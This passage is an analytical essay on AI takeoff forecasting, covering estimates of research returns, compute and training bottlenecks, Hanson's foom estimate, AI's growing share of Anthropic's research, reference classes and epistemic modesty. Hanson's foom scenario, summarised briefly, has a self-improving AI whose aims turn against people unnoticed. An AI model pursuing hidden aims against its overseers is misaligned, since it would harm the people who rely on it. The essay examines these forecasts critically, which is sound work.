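The quantity *r* already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. We can estimate it roughly from the same chip figures. The number of transistors doubled about twenty times between the early 1970s and the 2010s, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. So each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of the transistor count, which puts *r* at around 5. Davidson had earlier estimated *r* at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips now used in AI, though he and Eth think these figures may be somewhat too high.

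Chip research therefore became much less productive per person but still stayed far above the value at which a loop would accelerate. Progress in chips didn't become explosive, because better chips did not create more chip designers. The industry had to hire and train them, and could not double their number every two years. If AI could do the designers' work, better technology would bring more researchers, which is the change that the argument for a fast takeoff is about. Thorstad's figure shows that returns diminish, but not that they diminish steeply enough to stop the loop.

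He has a stronger case if returns diminish faster in the future than in the past. Eth and Davidson themselves suggest one way this could happen. Each time computing power grew, researchers could try ideas that had been impractical, which gave them a fresh supply of easy ones. With fixed hardware that supply would end, and the difficulty of finding new ideas might rise much faster than the historical data imply.

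Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for an acceleration to run out. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of its own development than others. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can make one cheaper without limit but can't improve the other, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. The table's assumption that *r* stays constant over ten doublings is therefore strong.

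Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a given amount of hardware can do. They see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. People vary widely in intelligence, and the human brain was only the first on Earth to be good enough for science. The brain also seems to learn with far less computation than AI does, so training methods can probably be improved a lot. This makes a long run of improvement possible, but nobody knows how hard it would be to find the better methods.

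Thorstad also objects that enormous growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as with the ratings of chess programs. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is rapid growth in those odds. We need to know how much more research a better AI would do to judge the loop, and we can't infer that from a chess rating.

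### Experiments and training runs

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing on final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% on experiments and similar work. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, a vast number of AI researchers would share the same chips. If experiments limited the pace of research, most of those researchers would be waiting for a turn, and doubling their number would achieve little.

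Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They add that small experiments can stand in for large ones. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's properties from systems that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. And with plenty of AI labour, researchers could plan each experiment much more carefully, look for mistakes before starting it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

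The first reply is weaker than it looks. Experiments that need less computing power help if researchers keep testing ideas on systems of the same size, but an idea that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one, as Eth and Davidson recognise. As the best systems grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them and use up the computing power saved. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive. How far they can may be the most important unanswered question about *r*, and it's the main reason Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate.

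Training the largest models also takes several months, but this need not rule out a doubling every few weeks, because developers can use some of their gains in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. At 75%, they will fit into eight months. Davidson estimated that the need for training would make the path to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. Efficiency gains used to shorten a run also can't be used to make the model more capable.

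Outside the scenario, companies would keep buying more chips. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this additional feedback loop is slower than the one through software. Local opposition can also slow it. They cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

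### From AI research to everything else

The feedback loop only requires AI to become better at improving AI, but a takeoff requires much more. In practice, the argument needs another premise, that an AI which becomes extremely good at AI research will also become extremely good at most other things. Good didn't need this premise because he defined his machine as one that surpasses people at everything.

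Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming, mathematics and much of AI research. But it may take years to find out whether a company has chosen the right strategy. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, so AI could improve rapidly at software and mathematics but only slowly at messier work.

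The two may not stay separate for long. An AI working on narrow problems might discover how to learn from very few examples, which is much of what it would need for the messier ones. AI research also seems to need some broad abilities, such as judging which questions are worth asking. Without them, the loop would depend on people for that part of the work, but an AI that had them could probably use them outside AI research too.

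### Hanson's estimate of less than one percent

In 2023, Hanson put the chance of the foom scenario at "much less than one percent" because it requires several things to happen, each of which he considered unlikely. One AI system has to find a way of improving itself that works far better than anything available to its rivals. It has to become much smarter than everyone else in nearly all important areas while managing enormous internal coordination problems. It must also be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool. Finally, its aims have to turn against people without anyone noticing in time.

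The steps in such a list aren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities makes the whole list look too improbable. A system that had found a vastly better way to improve itself would quite probably become smarter in most areas, and a system that smart could probably cope with its internal coordination. If there were five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.24%. (The percentages here are illustrative and aren't Hanson's.) If the first step has a 30% chance and each of the other four has a 70% chance *given that the earlier ones have happened*, the chance of all five is 7%, about thirty times as high. A person who accepted either number would agree with Hanson that foom is unlikely, but a 7% chance of losing control of the world is much more serious than a 0.24% chance.

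People often make this mistake when they break a forecast into stages. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives about a 2% chance of winning. Trump won, and the later stages turned out to be much easier for a candidate who had survived the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". He adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely.

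Hanson still has a point, because a detailed story is less probable than a vague one. Anyone who finds foom likely ought to be able to go through the same list and say which steps they consider nearly certain, and why. People who picture foom as a single event, "the AI takes off", can easily forget that it has several parts, each of which could fail.

His estimate also covers a much narrower scenario than a fast takeoff. Eth and Davidson's loop doesn't require a single system that outgrows its rivals, hidden intentions or even an AI with its own goals. It could run across a whole industry using AI tools that only follow instructions. Someone could consistently accept both Hanson's 1% for foom and Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60% for a software intelligence explosion. People often confuse the two, which lets both sides feel that the evidence supports them.

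### How much AI research AI does now

Hanson's other argument in *Foom Update* was that recent progress in AI gave little support to the foom scenario. The impressive systems of the time, he wrote, did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". People had designed fairly simple programs and trained them on huge amounts of data, which looked nothing like an AI rewriting itself. However, he thought recent progress was only weak evidence about AI that was still a long way off.

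AI's part in AI research has grown a lot since then. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, which means it does large parts of a task under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

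Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. There is no standard method for measurements like this, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for the method alone to explain, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

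Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster research is going. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about a third faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already has this problem, because Claude produces so much code that the people who review it have become the bottleneck. Faster review, perhaps by AI, would move the bottleneck somewhere else.

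Other measurements show AI improving at research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is much easier than having the idea for it. Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If that result holds up elsewhere, it matters more than the amount of code, because people were expected to keep the job of choosing what to try.

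Hanson's remark that AI does almost nothing to improve itself is therefore out of date. His doubts about foom have held up better. Anthropic describes a company in which thousands of people and AI agents work together on the next model. That is much closer to the early part of the gradual, industry-wide loop in Eth and Davidson's model than to one system improving itself in isolation.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether that loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more researchers or chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points. With a return to research of 1, the loop will accelerate only if those points more than double the amount of research done, which requires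 roughly 15% more research for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9% at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the staff's figure is very likely too high, because people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them and productive engineers still have to wait for experiments. If the true gain was twofold, it works out to only 4% a point.

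This looks like good evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but the 15% threshold depends on a return to research of 1. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, as one cited estimate suggests, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the reported productivity gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. The range of published estimates is therefore wide enough to reverse the conclusion, but only when a high estimate of efficiency growth is combined with an optimistic reading of the staff's survey answers.

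The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from being almost useless for research to being part of most of it, so the latest figure is probably higher. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI can do, two members of the team call the calculation "very loose". They list many things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid one. The least certain number in the calculation is how much more research a team gets done with a slightly better AI. An AI company could measure it by randomly giving some teams the new model and others the old one, then comparing what they achieve.

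## Arguing from past cases and arguing from mechanisms

The estimates of *r* come from a model of how AI research works. Another way to forecast a takeoff is to look at how similar past events turned out. Yudkowsky mostly argues from mechanisms and Hanson mostly from past cases, so their disagreement about AI is partly about how to forecast something that has never happened.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates the difference in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers were all close to two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long similar teams had needed. Fox, who had just written down about two years himself, said that about 40% of them had never finished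 and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

The two-year guesses were *inside view* forecasts, based on a model of how the particular case works. Fox took an *outside view* when he described the other teams, forecasting from how similar past cases had turned out. Those teams were his *reference class*, the past cases he compared the new one with.

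The outside view usually gives better forecasts for familiar projects because a plan includes only the problems that somebody has thought of. Nobody can foresee every illness, quarrel and change of government policy, but earlier teams had similar trouble, so the time they took already includes it. People also tend to be optimistic about their own work, and looking at other people's projects helps correct for that.

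Fox knew of several teams that had done much the same job, but nobody has seen an AI takeoff. A forecaster therefore has to pick events that resemble one in some respects and decide whether the resemblance is close enough. Any event belongs to many classes, and these can give very different forecasts, a difficulty called the *reference class problem*.

### The argument about method in 2008

Early in the foom debate, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%. In his post "Setting the Stage", Hanson traced the gap to their methods. He preferred to apply standard ideas to unusual topics, and he took most of those ideas from economists who study growth. Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had worked out himself, which few others had adopted or tested on a range of cases.

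In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view works well for things like writing textbooks, and that engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they know precisely how each part behaves. But he thought that neither the outside view nor precise calculation works when something new changes the underlying causes. In that situation, people who try the outside view just argue about which past cases are similar. He recommended working out roughly how the new causes will act, and drawing conclusions only where the argument clearly favors one side.

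Yudkowsky's example was the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers thinking at human speed produce that trend. He was sure that progress would speed up if minds running a million times faster did the engineering, however steady the trend had been, but he wouldn't say by how much. When Hanson suggested checking the theory against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that the theory ought to give numbers.

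Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that all reasoning about a thing keeps some of its features and ignores the rest, and that the right choice of features depends on the question. A hammer's length and conductivity matter when deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, while its volume and mass matter when working out how hard it is to carry around, and neither description is deeper than the other. He thought the useful descriptions for the creation of machine minds came from the economics of innovation, where thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them out on other cases.

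In "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky asked how Hanson knew which features to keep. Volume and mass aren't quite enough for the hammer, because shape matters too. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is annoying to carry. We see this immediately because we picture somebody trying to get it into a toolbox, so thinking about causes had been guiding the choice of features. When Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry, he likewise relied on a view about causes that he hadn't spelled out.

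Yudkowsky seems right about this, but that doesn't make his own account of the causes reliable. Kahneman's team also had a story about how their book would get written. Yudkowsky pointed out that a biochemist who had never seen anyone drink hemlock could still predict that it would kill Socrates, from knowing what it does to nerves and muscles. The biochemist can do this because other people have thoroughly studied nerves, muscles and organic molecules. In 2008 nobody had studied the parts of the self-improvement loop nearly as thoroughly, and the estimates of *r* are an early attempt to do so.

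Hanson's ideas had a better record, but economists had tested them on economies in which people did nearly all the thinking. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether those ideas would still apply when machines did the thinking. Yudkowsky admitted that he struggled to think of a historical case in which his kind of forecast had conflicted with an extrapolation from past trends, so neither of them could show whose method works better when the causes of a trend change.

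### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo returned to this argument in a 2021 conversation. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he says that Yudkowsky's early work focused too much on one very powerful idea, a mind that keeps improving itself, and too little on how messy such ideas become in practice. According to *3rd discussion*, Ngo's summary of the exchange, this led Yudkowsky to expect a dramatic jump with little time beforehand for people to learn and prepare. In fact, AI became far more capable through deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, while still doing very little to improve itself.

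Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed this, but he described the mistake differently. He argued that saying the world is messy doesn't help a forecaster who can't tell how the messiness will change the outcome. He compared himself to someone who worries about how an app will handle a million users, when the company will fail much earlier because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The worry may still be sound. Similarly, he thought his claims about self-improvement were still true of a sufficiently advanced AI, but developers had first found that they could get powerful systems just by using an enormous number of chips.

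Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument as a forecast also assumes that nothing else will happen first and make it less relevant, and that with this assumption included, the argument was wrong. He added that if someone had told us in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI, we should have become less confident that self-improvement was the right focus, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

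This is a good objection to confidence in any one route to superhuman AI, but a weaker one to expecting rapid progress, because the surprise was that AI could advance quickly without improving itself. Yudkowsky said he had been so busy answering Hanson that he failed to consider how reality might differ from his own views in the direction away from Hanson's. A forecaster who allows for messiness should probably widen the range of possible speeds at both ends.

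### One question and three reference classes

The world economy currently doubles about every fifteen years. Three commonly used reference classes imply very different answers about how long a doubling will take once AI can do most of the work that people do, and about whether the gains will spread widely or go to whoever develops that AI first.

The first is ordinary technology. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson notes that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and that no particular technology had much visible effect on the figures. An economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one does little for the whole. If AI belongs in this class, world output should keep doubling about every fifteen years.

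Hanson had used a case from this class against foom. The engineer Douglas Engelbart realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build better ones still. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had any of them. If any small group could have improved its own tools until it left everyone else behind, Engelbart's had an excellent chance. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson saw this as an example of his general point that innovation depends on many small improvements by different people. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted that anyone would compare a computer mouse to an AI that redesigns itself.

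Hanson prefers to compare AI with past changes in the growth rate of the whole economy. He estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming therefore made growth roughly 250 times as fast, and industry made it 60 times as fast again. If AI sped up growth by a similar factor, the doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months.

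People worried about AI tend to cite the rise of humans among the primates. Human brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people now decide whether chimpanzees survive. This case is mainly evidence about which species comes to dominate, because it is hard to say what a growth rate would mean for apes. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, does offer a comparison. The largest animal brains had been doubling in size about every 34 million years, while the hunters' economy doubled about every 224,000 years, 150 times as fast. If today's economic growth sped up by the same factor, the economy would double about every five weeks. As Hanson says, brain size and economic output aren't directly comparable, so this figure is little more than a curiosity.

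| Reference class | Doubling time of the world economy | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technologies | About 15 years, as now | Most people, as the technology spreads |
| Changes in economic growth | Three weeks to three months | Early adopters most, then much of the world |
| The rise of humans | About five weeks, on a very loose comparison | One species, with almost nothing for the others |

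The longest and shortest doubling times in the table differ by a factor of about 250. Even a single case can support opposite conclusions. The rise of humans was extremely fast compared with ordinary evolution, but it took around two million years, so someone could also use it to argue that a takeoff will leave us plenty of time. It doesn't give the timescale Yudkowsky had in mind, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

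We can sometimes choose between classes by asking why the cases turned out as they did. Hanson thought early innovators in farming and industry won less completely than the first living things because information had become much easier to copy. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human brains, but a hunter could learn to farm and a country could buy steam engines. So the rise of humans looks like a poor guide to who gains from AI if rivals can copy the leading company, and a much better one if they can't.

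### A fast forecast from an outside view

The outside view can also support forecasts of very fast growth, although people often associate it with caution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions". That is accurate as a contrast with foom, but by Hanson's figures those revolutions made growth at least 60 times faster. In *AI Risk Again*, a 2023 post, he says that if past trends continue, at some point in the next few centuries the economy will probably enter a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause. The transition would be a slow takeoff, but an economy that afterwards doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year.

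Hanson also described a quicker version in IEEE Spectrum. He calculated that if the change were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reports that Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, but he expects extremely fast change once powerful AI arrives.

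The forecast of such rapid growth depends heavily on how he divides up the past. His 1998 paper fits two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The model he prefers has three eras (hunting, farming and industry) and allows the change from one to the next to be sudden or gradual. It implies that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next era, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The other model adds four growing economies together. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it splits the industrial era in two and so includes some much smaller speed-ups. Under this model, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

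Hanson has acknowledged this uncertainty. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to an email list, he gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the data "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. During the foom debate, he estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue.

His preferred model also predicts when the next transition will happen by assuming that the industrial era will see as much growth as one of the earlier eras did. Using the farming and hunting eras gives dates of 1976 and 1996, which have both passed. In his 2008 article he said that we might be overdue, and that a comparison with the growth of animal brains would put the transition at around 2075. Two past economic transitions provide little evidence about the date of the next one, and not much more about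 its speed.

Dividing history into eras may itself be a mistake. Karnofsky's *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that modern growth could result from continuous acceleration instead of a switch to a new mode. But such a curve can give impossible results if taken literally. The one Hanson fitted to his data reached infinite output in 2004. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much earlier prediction by the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth in coal extraction and concluded that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

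A more modest use of the same history seems safer. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes an "ignorance perspective". On this view, even if we don't trust any detailed theory of why growth sped up in the past, we know that it did, so we should give some probability to its happening again. This is enough to reject the view that a great acceleration is absurd, but not enough to be confident that one is coming.

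*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2023 post, objects that he has no rule for when to extrapolate. Nobody would use the usual length of economic transitions to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. We know that economic history is irrelevant to that question because we have already thought about what bombs do, so we have to consider the mechanism first. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic had complained about his way of estimating rates without offering another one. This was fair, since uncertainty about the right method doesn't make a fast takeoff more likely. Estimates of *r* now provide another way, although they are rough too.

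Hanson doesn't rely on past cases alone either. In 2008 he gave three reasons why machines with human ability would speed up growth. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one. The cost of workers would start to fall as fast as the cost of computing, which falls faster than the economy grows. And a larger computer industry would improve computers more quickly. This is an inside view, and without something like it there would be little reason to group AI with farming and industry.

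### Whether to drop the term "outside view"

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the phrase. He had once urged effective altruists to use the outside view much more, but changed his mind after noticing how many different things they meant by it. They used the term for reasoning from a proper reference class with data, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias or reacting to how strange an idea sounded. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

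This matters because the evidence for the outside view is evidence for using reference classes. Someone who says "on the outside view, foom is unlikely" sounds as though they are doing what Fox did, but they may only mean that foom reminds them of science fiction. Kokotajlo's subtler example is of people who notice that their community attracts believers in early AI and move their own forecasts later to compensate. That may be sensible, but they choose the size of the adjustment by intuition, and they usually consider only one bias when others may push the opposite way. He doesn't object to any of these methods, but he wants people to say which one they are using.

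One reviewer of the post answered that people misuse plenty of good words, and that asking them what they mean would be enough. Another had kept using both terms because they help distinguish looking for patterns from looking at mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth transitions "the outside view" made his reasoning sound stronger than it was. That seems right, because Fox had many similar teams to draw on, while Hanson has two economic transitions and some guesses about earlier ones. It would be more accurate to call his argument an analogy supported by some data.

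Reference classes can be useful even though people are free to pick the one that gives the answer they want. Forecasters face the same choice about ordinary political events, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that good forecasters still benefited from using reference classes. However, his questions were about the near future and had far more precedents than a takeoff does.

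Using several classes at once also makes it harder to be overconfident. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives ordinary technologies a weight of 60%, growth transitions 30% and the rise of humans 10%. They should then put the chance of an enormous acceleration at around 40%. Someone who is 95% sure of one has to give ordinary technologies a weight of 5% or less and explain why. They may have a good explanation, such as that no earlier technology could do research, but their confidence then depends on it, and they should ask how often similar explanations have been wrong.

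### "AI as Normal Technology" and *AI 2027*

Two well-known forecasts from April 2025 show that these methods can still lead to very different conclusions. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large, as electricity's were, but to take decades, because inventing something is only the first step. Companies then have to turn it into useful products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades.

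*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI takes over more and more of its own development. The company goes from AI that can replace its best programmers to superintelligence within a year. To estimate the speed, the forecasters asked how long human researchers would need to get from each level of ability to the next. They then shortened each stage according to how much they expected AI to be speeding up research by that point. This is an inside view, broadly like the feedback model.

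Both forecasts mix the two methods. The *AI 2027* forecasters extended past trends in AI's abilities to estimate when the first stage would begin. Narayanan and Kapoor give causes as well as precedents, including the time it takes to show that a system is safe enough for a hospital. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society come mainly from different beliefs about how technology has changed in the past, and much less from technical facts about AI. There is surely some truth in this, since Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor can all read the same test results. But the two forecasts partly concern different things, so these beliefs don't explain the whole disagreement.

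The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly businesses adopt a new technology, but much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI company can improve its own AI. The company doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its AI, and the AI might help design a better version of itself, which electric motors could not do. AI research could therefore speed up greatly inside a few companies while hospitals and law firms changed slowly, and both forecasts would be partly right for a while. The forecasts would still differ on how much power the leading company's AI could gain before the rest of the world had adopted it.

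## When it is reasonable to disagree with most experts

Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor all know that capable people disagree with them after looking at much the same evidence. *Epistemic modesty* is the policy of moving one's beliefs towards those of equally or better informed people who disagree. However good the arguments seemed, a strictly modest person could not have been confident of a fast takeoff in 2008, when few AI researchers took the idea seriously. If modesty is the right policy, the early believers were overconfident even if they turn out to be right.

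### The case for deferring

Hanson had defended modesty before the foom debate began. "Are Disagreements Honest?" (2004), which he wrote with the economist Tyler Cowen, starts from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. The theorem applies to two people who reason perfectly by the rules of probability and who would believe the same things if they had the same information. Once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal, even if they haven't exchanged reasons. For example, if one puts the chance of rain at 30% and the other says 80%, the first can infer that the second has probably noticed something, such as a dark cloud.

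Cowen and Hanson thought that human error did not excuse persistent disagreement, since someone who knows that people make mistakes has no obvious reason to think the mistake is the other person's. They suggested that disagreements last because people assume they reason better than others do. Since people object when anyone else makes this assumption, Cowen and Hanson concluded that most disagreements are dishonest, although the people involved may be deceiving themselves too. Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew Aumann's agreement theorem, but they were still far apart after weeks of arguing about a fast AI takeoff.

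The philosopher Adam Elga gave a different argument in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007). Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish, and each thinks a different horse won. Elga held that each should consider the other equally likely to be right. If you instead favoured your own judgement every time this happened, after a hundred such races you would believe that you had been right in most of them. It would be absurd to conclude from this that you had the better eye, without having seen a photograph of any finish.

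Elga's rule applies only to a *peer*, someone you would have thought equally likely to be right before you heard their answer. He accepted that people who disagree about ethics or politics usually disagree about many related questions, so neither regards the other as a peer. Hanson and Yudkowsky were in this position because they also disagreed about brains, evolution and the economics of innovation. The exception is reasonable, but it lets people avoid applying the rule by thinking less of anyone who disagrees with them.

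Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, recommended a much stronger form of modesty to effective altruists and rationalists. He argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally capable person. If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his equal, is 40% sure, a stranger who knows nothing about trees would do best to say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equals, so they should say 60% too. With a hundred independent judges, the error of the average is about a tenth of one judge's typical error. Where real experts exist, Lewis argued that an amateur's opinion adds almost nothing to theirs, as a sundial adds almost nothing for someone who can read an atomic clock.

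Lewis was especially critical of people who find a fault in the experts and conclude that they can ignore them. Economists may be politically biased, but amateur economists have political biases too and know less economics. He thought such critics need to answer the question "How are you better?" He also suggested that anyone who believes they have an argument the experts have missed could test it by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds. If most of them don't, the argument was probably weaker than it seemed.

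One worry about modesty is that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. Lewis's answer was to keep two estimates, one for how things look to you and another that accounts for everyone else's opinion. A researcher can then spend years on an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably wrong. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* traced the distinction back to 2008, when rationalists were discussing what to call the two kinds of belief. So someone in 2008 could have worked full time on fast AI takeoff and still given it a low probability.

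Philosophers have raised other objections to modesty. Daoust describes a common argument that people should adopt whatever standards they think lead to the truth most reliably, so a coherent person must regard their own standards as among the best. But deferring to experts can be one of those standards, so this doesn't show that we should trust our own arguments about AI. A more awkward objection is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, and a modest person should presumably defer to them. Lewis admitted he had no complete answer and made an exception for beliefs about modesty itself.

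### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Lewis's essay appeared on 29 October 2017, a day after Yudkowsky began posting chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book with nearly the opposite message. Yudkowsky agreed that experts usually know best, but thought that they could be collectively wrong when nobody who could correct a mistake would gain by doing so, and that outsiders could sometimes recognise these situations.

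Yudkowsky's standard example of a judgement that outsiders should trust is the price of a large company's shares. Anyone who noticed that the price was clearly too low could get rich by buying shares, which would raise the price. He contrasted this with the Bank of Japan, which he and several economists thought had created too little money for years. Its governors would not have become rich by changing course, and its critics could not correct the policy by trading. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and Yudkowsky took what followed as confirmation that the critics had been right. He had chosen between groups of economists rather than working out his own monetary theory, and he thought this was how outsiders would most often do better than the official view.

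In another example, Yudkowsky relied on himself. His wife had severe winter depression, and the small light box that doctors recommend hadn't helped. He found no study of much brighter light, so he filled their home with more than a hundred bulbs, and she improved. One patient without a comparison is weak evidence about whether brighter light works. But the experiment was cheap and harmless, and he would have known within weeks if it had failed. Someone who disagrees with experts about AI takeoff can't run a test like this.

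Yudkowsky's theory explains why the silence of AI researchers in 2008 might have meant little. They won grants and promotions for results, not for correct opinions about superhuman machines. Some later evidence supports this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said people feared losing funding. If that was true in 2025, academics were probably at least as cautious in 2008.

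If experts have bad incentives, their opinion is weak evidence, but that doesn't make an outsider's opinion any better. People on LessWrong had their own incentives to favour bold theories. Yudkowsky answered that some people being deluded doesn't stop everyone else from knowing things, just as people who are awake can know it even though dreamers may wrongly believe they are awake. That is true, but to tell whether he is awake, a person needs some sign that dreamers lack. For a contrarian, that sign would have to be something like a record of disagreeing and turning out to be right.

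Lewis doubted that anyone had a good enough record to justify siding with them over most experts. The best contrarians he knew of resembled an "epistemic venture capitalist", whose bold guesses are right more often than chance but still usually wrong. He thought their opinions should make us less confident in the consensus but not persuade us to adopt their views.

### A contrarian claim with good evidence

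A calculation shows why Lewis could be right about this even when a contrarian has strong evidence. Suppose one in 50 contrarian claims of a certain kind is true, a figure chosen only for illustration because nobody has counted. Among 1,000 such claims, 20 are true and 980 are false. Suppose also that some kind of evidence turns up for half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, so it is ten times as likely to turn up when a claim is true. It will turn up for 10 true claims and 49 false ones. A claim with this evidence therefore has a 10 in 59 chance of being true, or about 17%.

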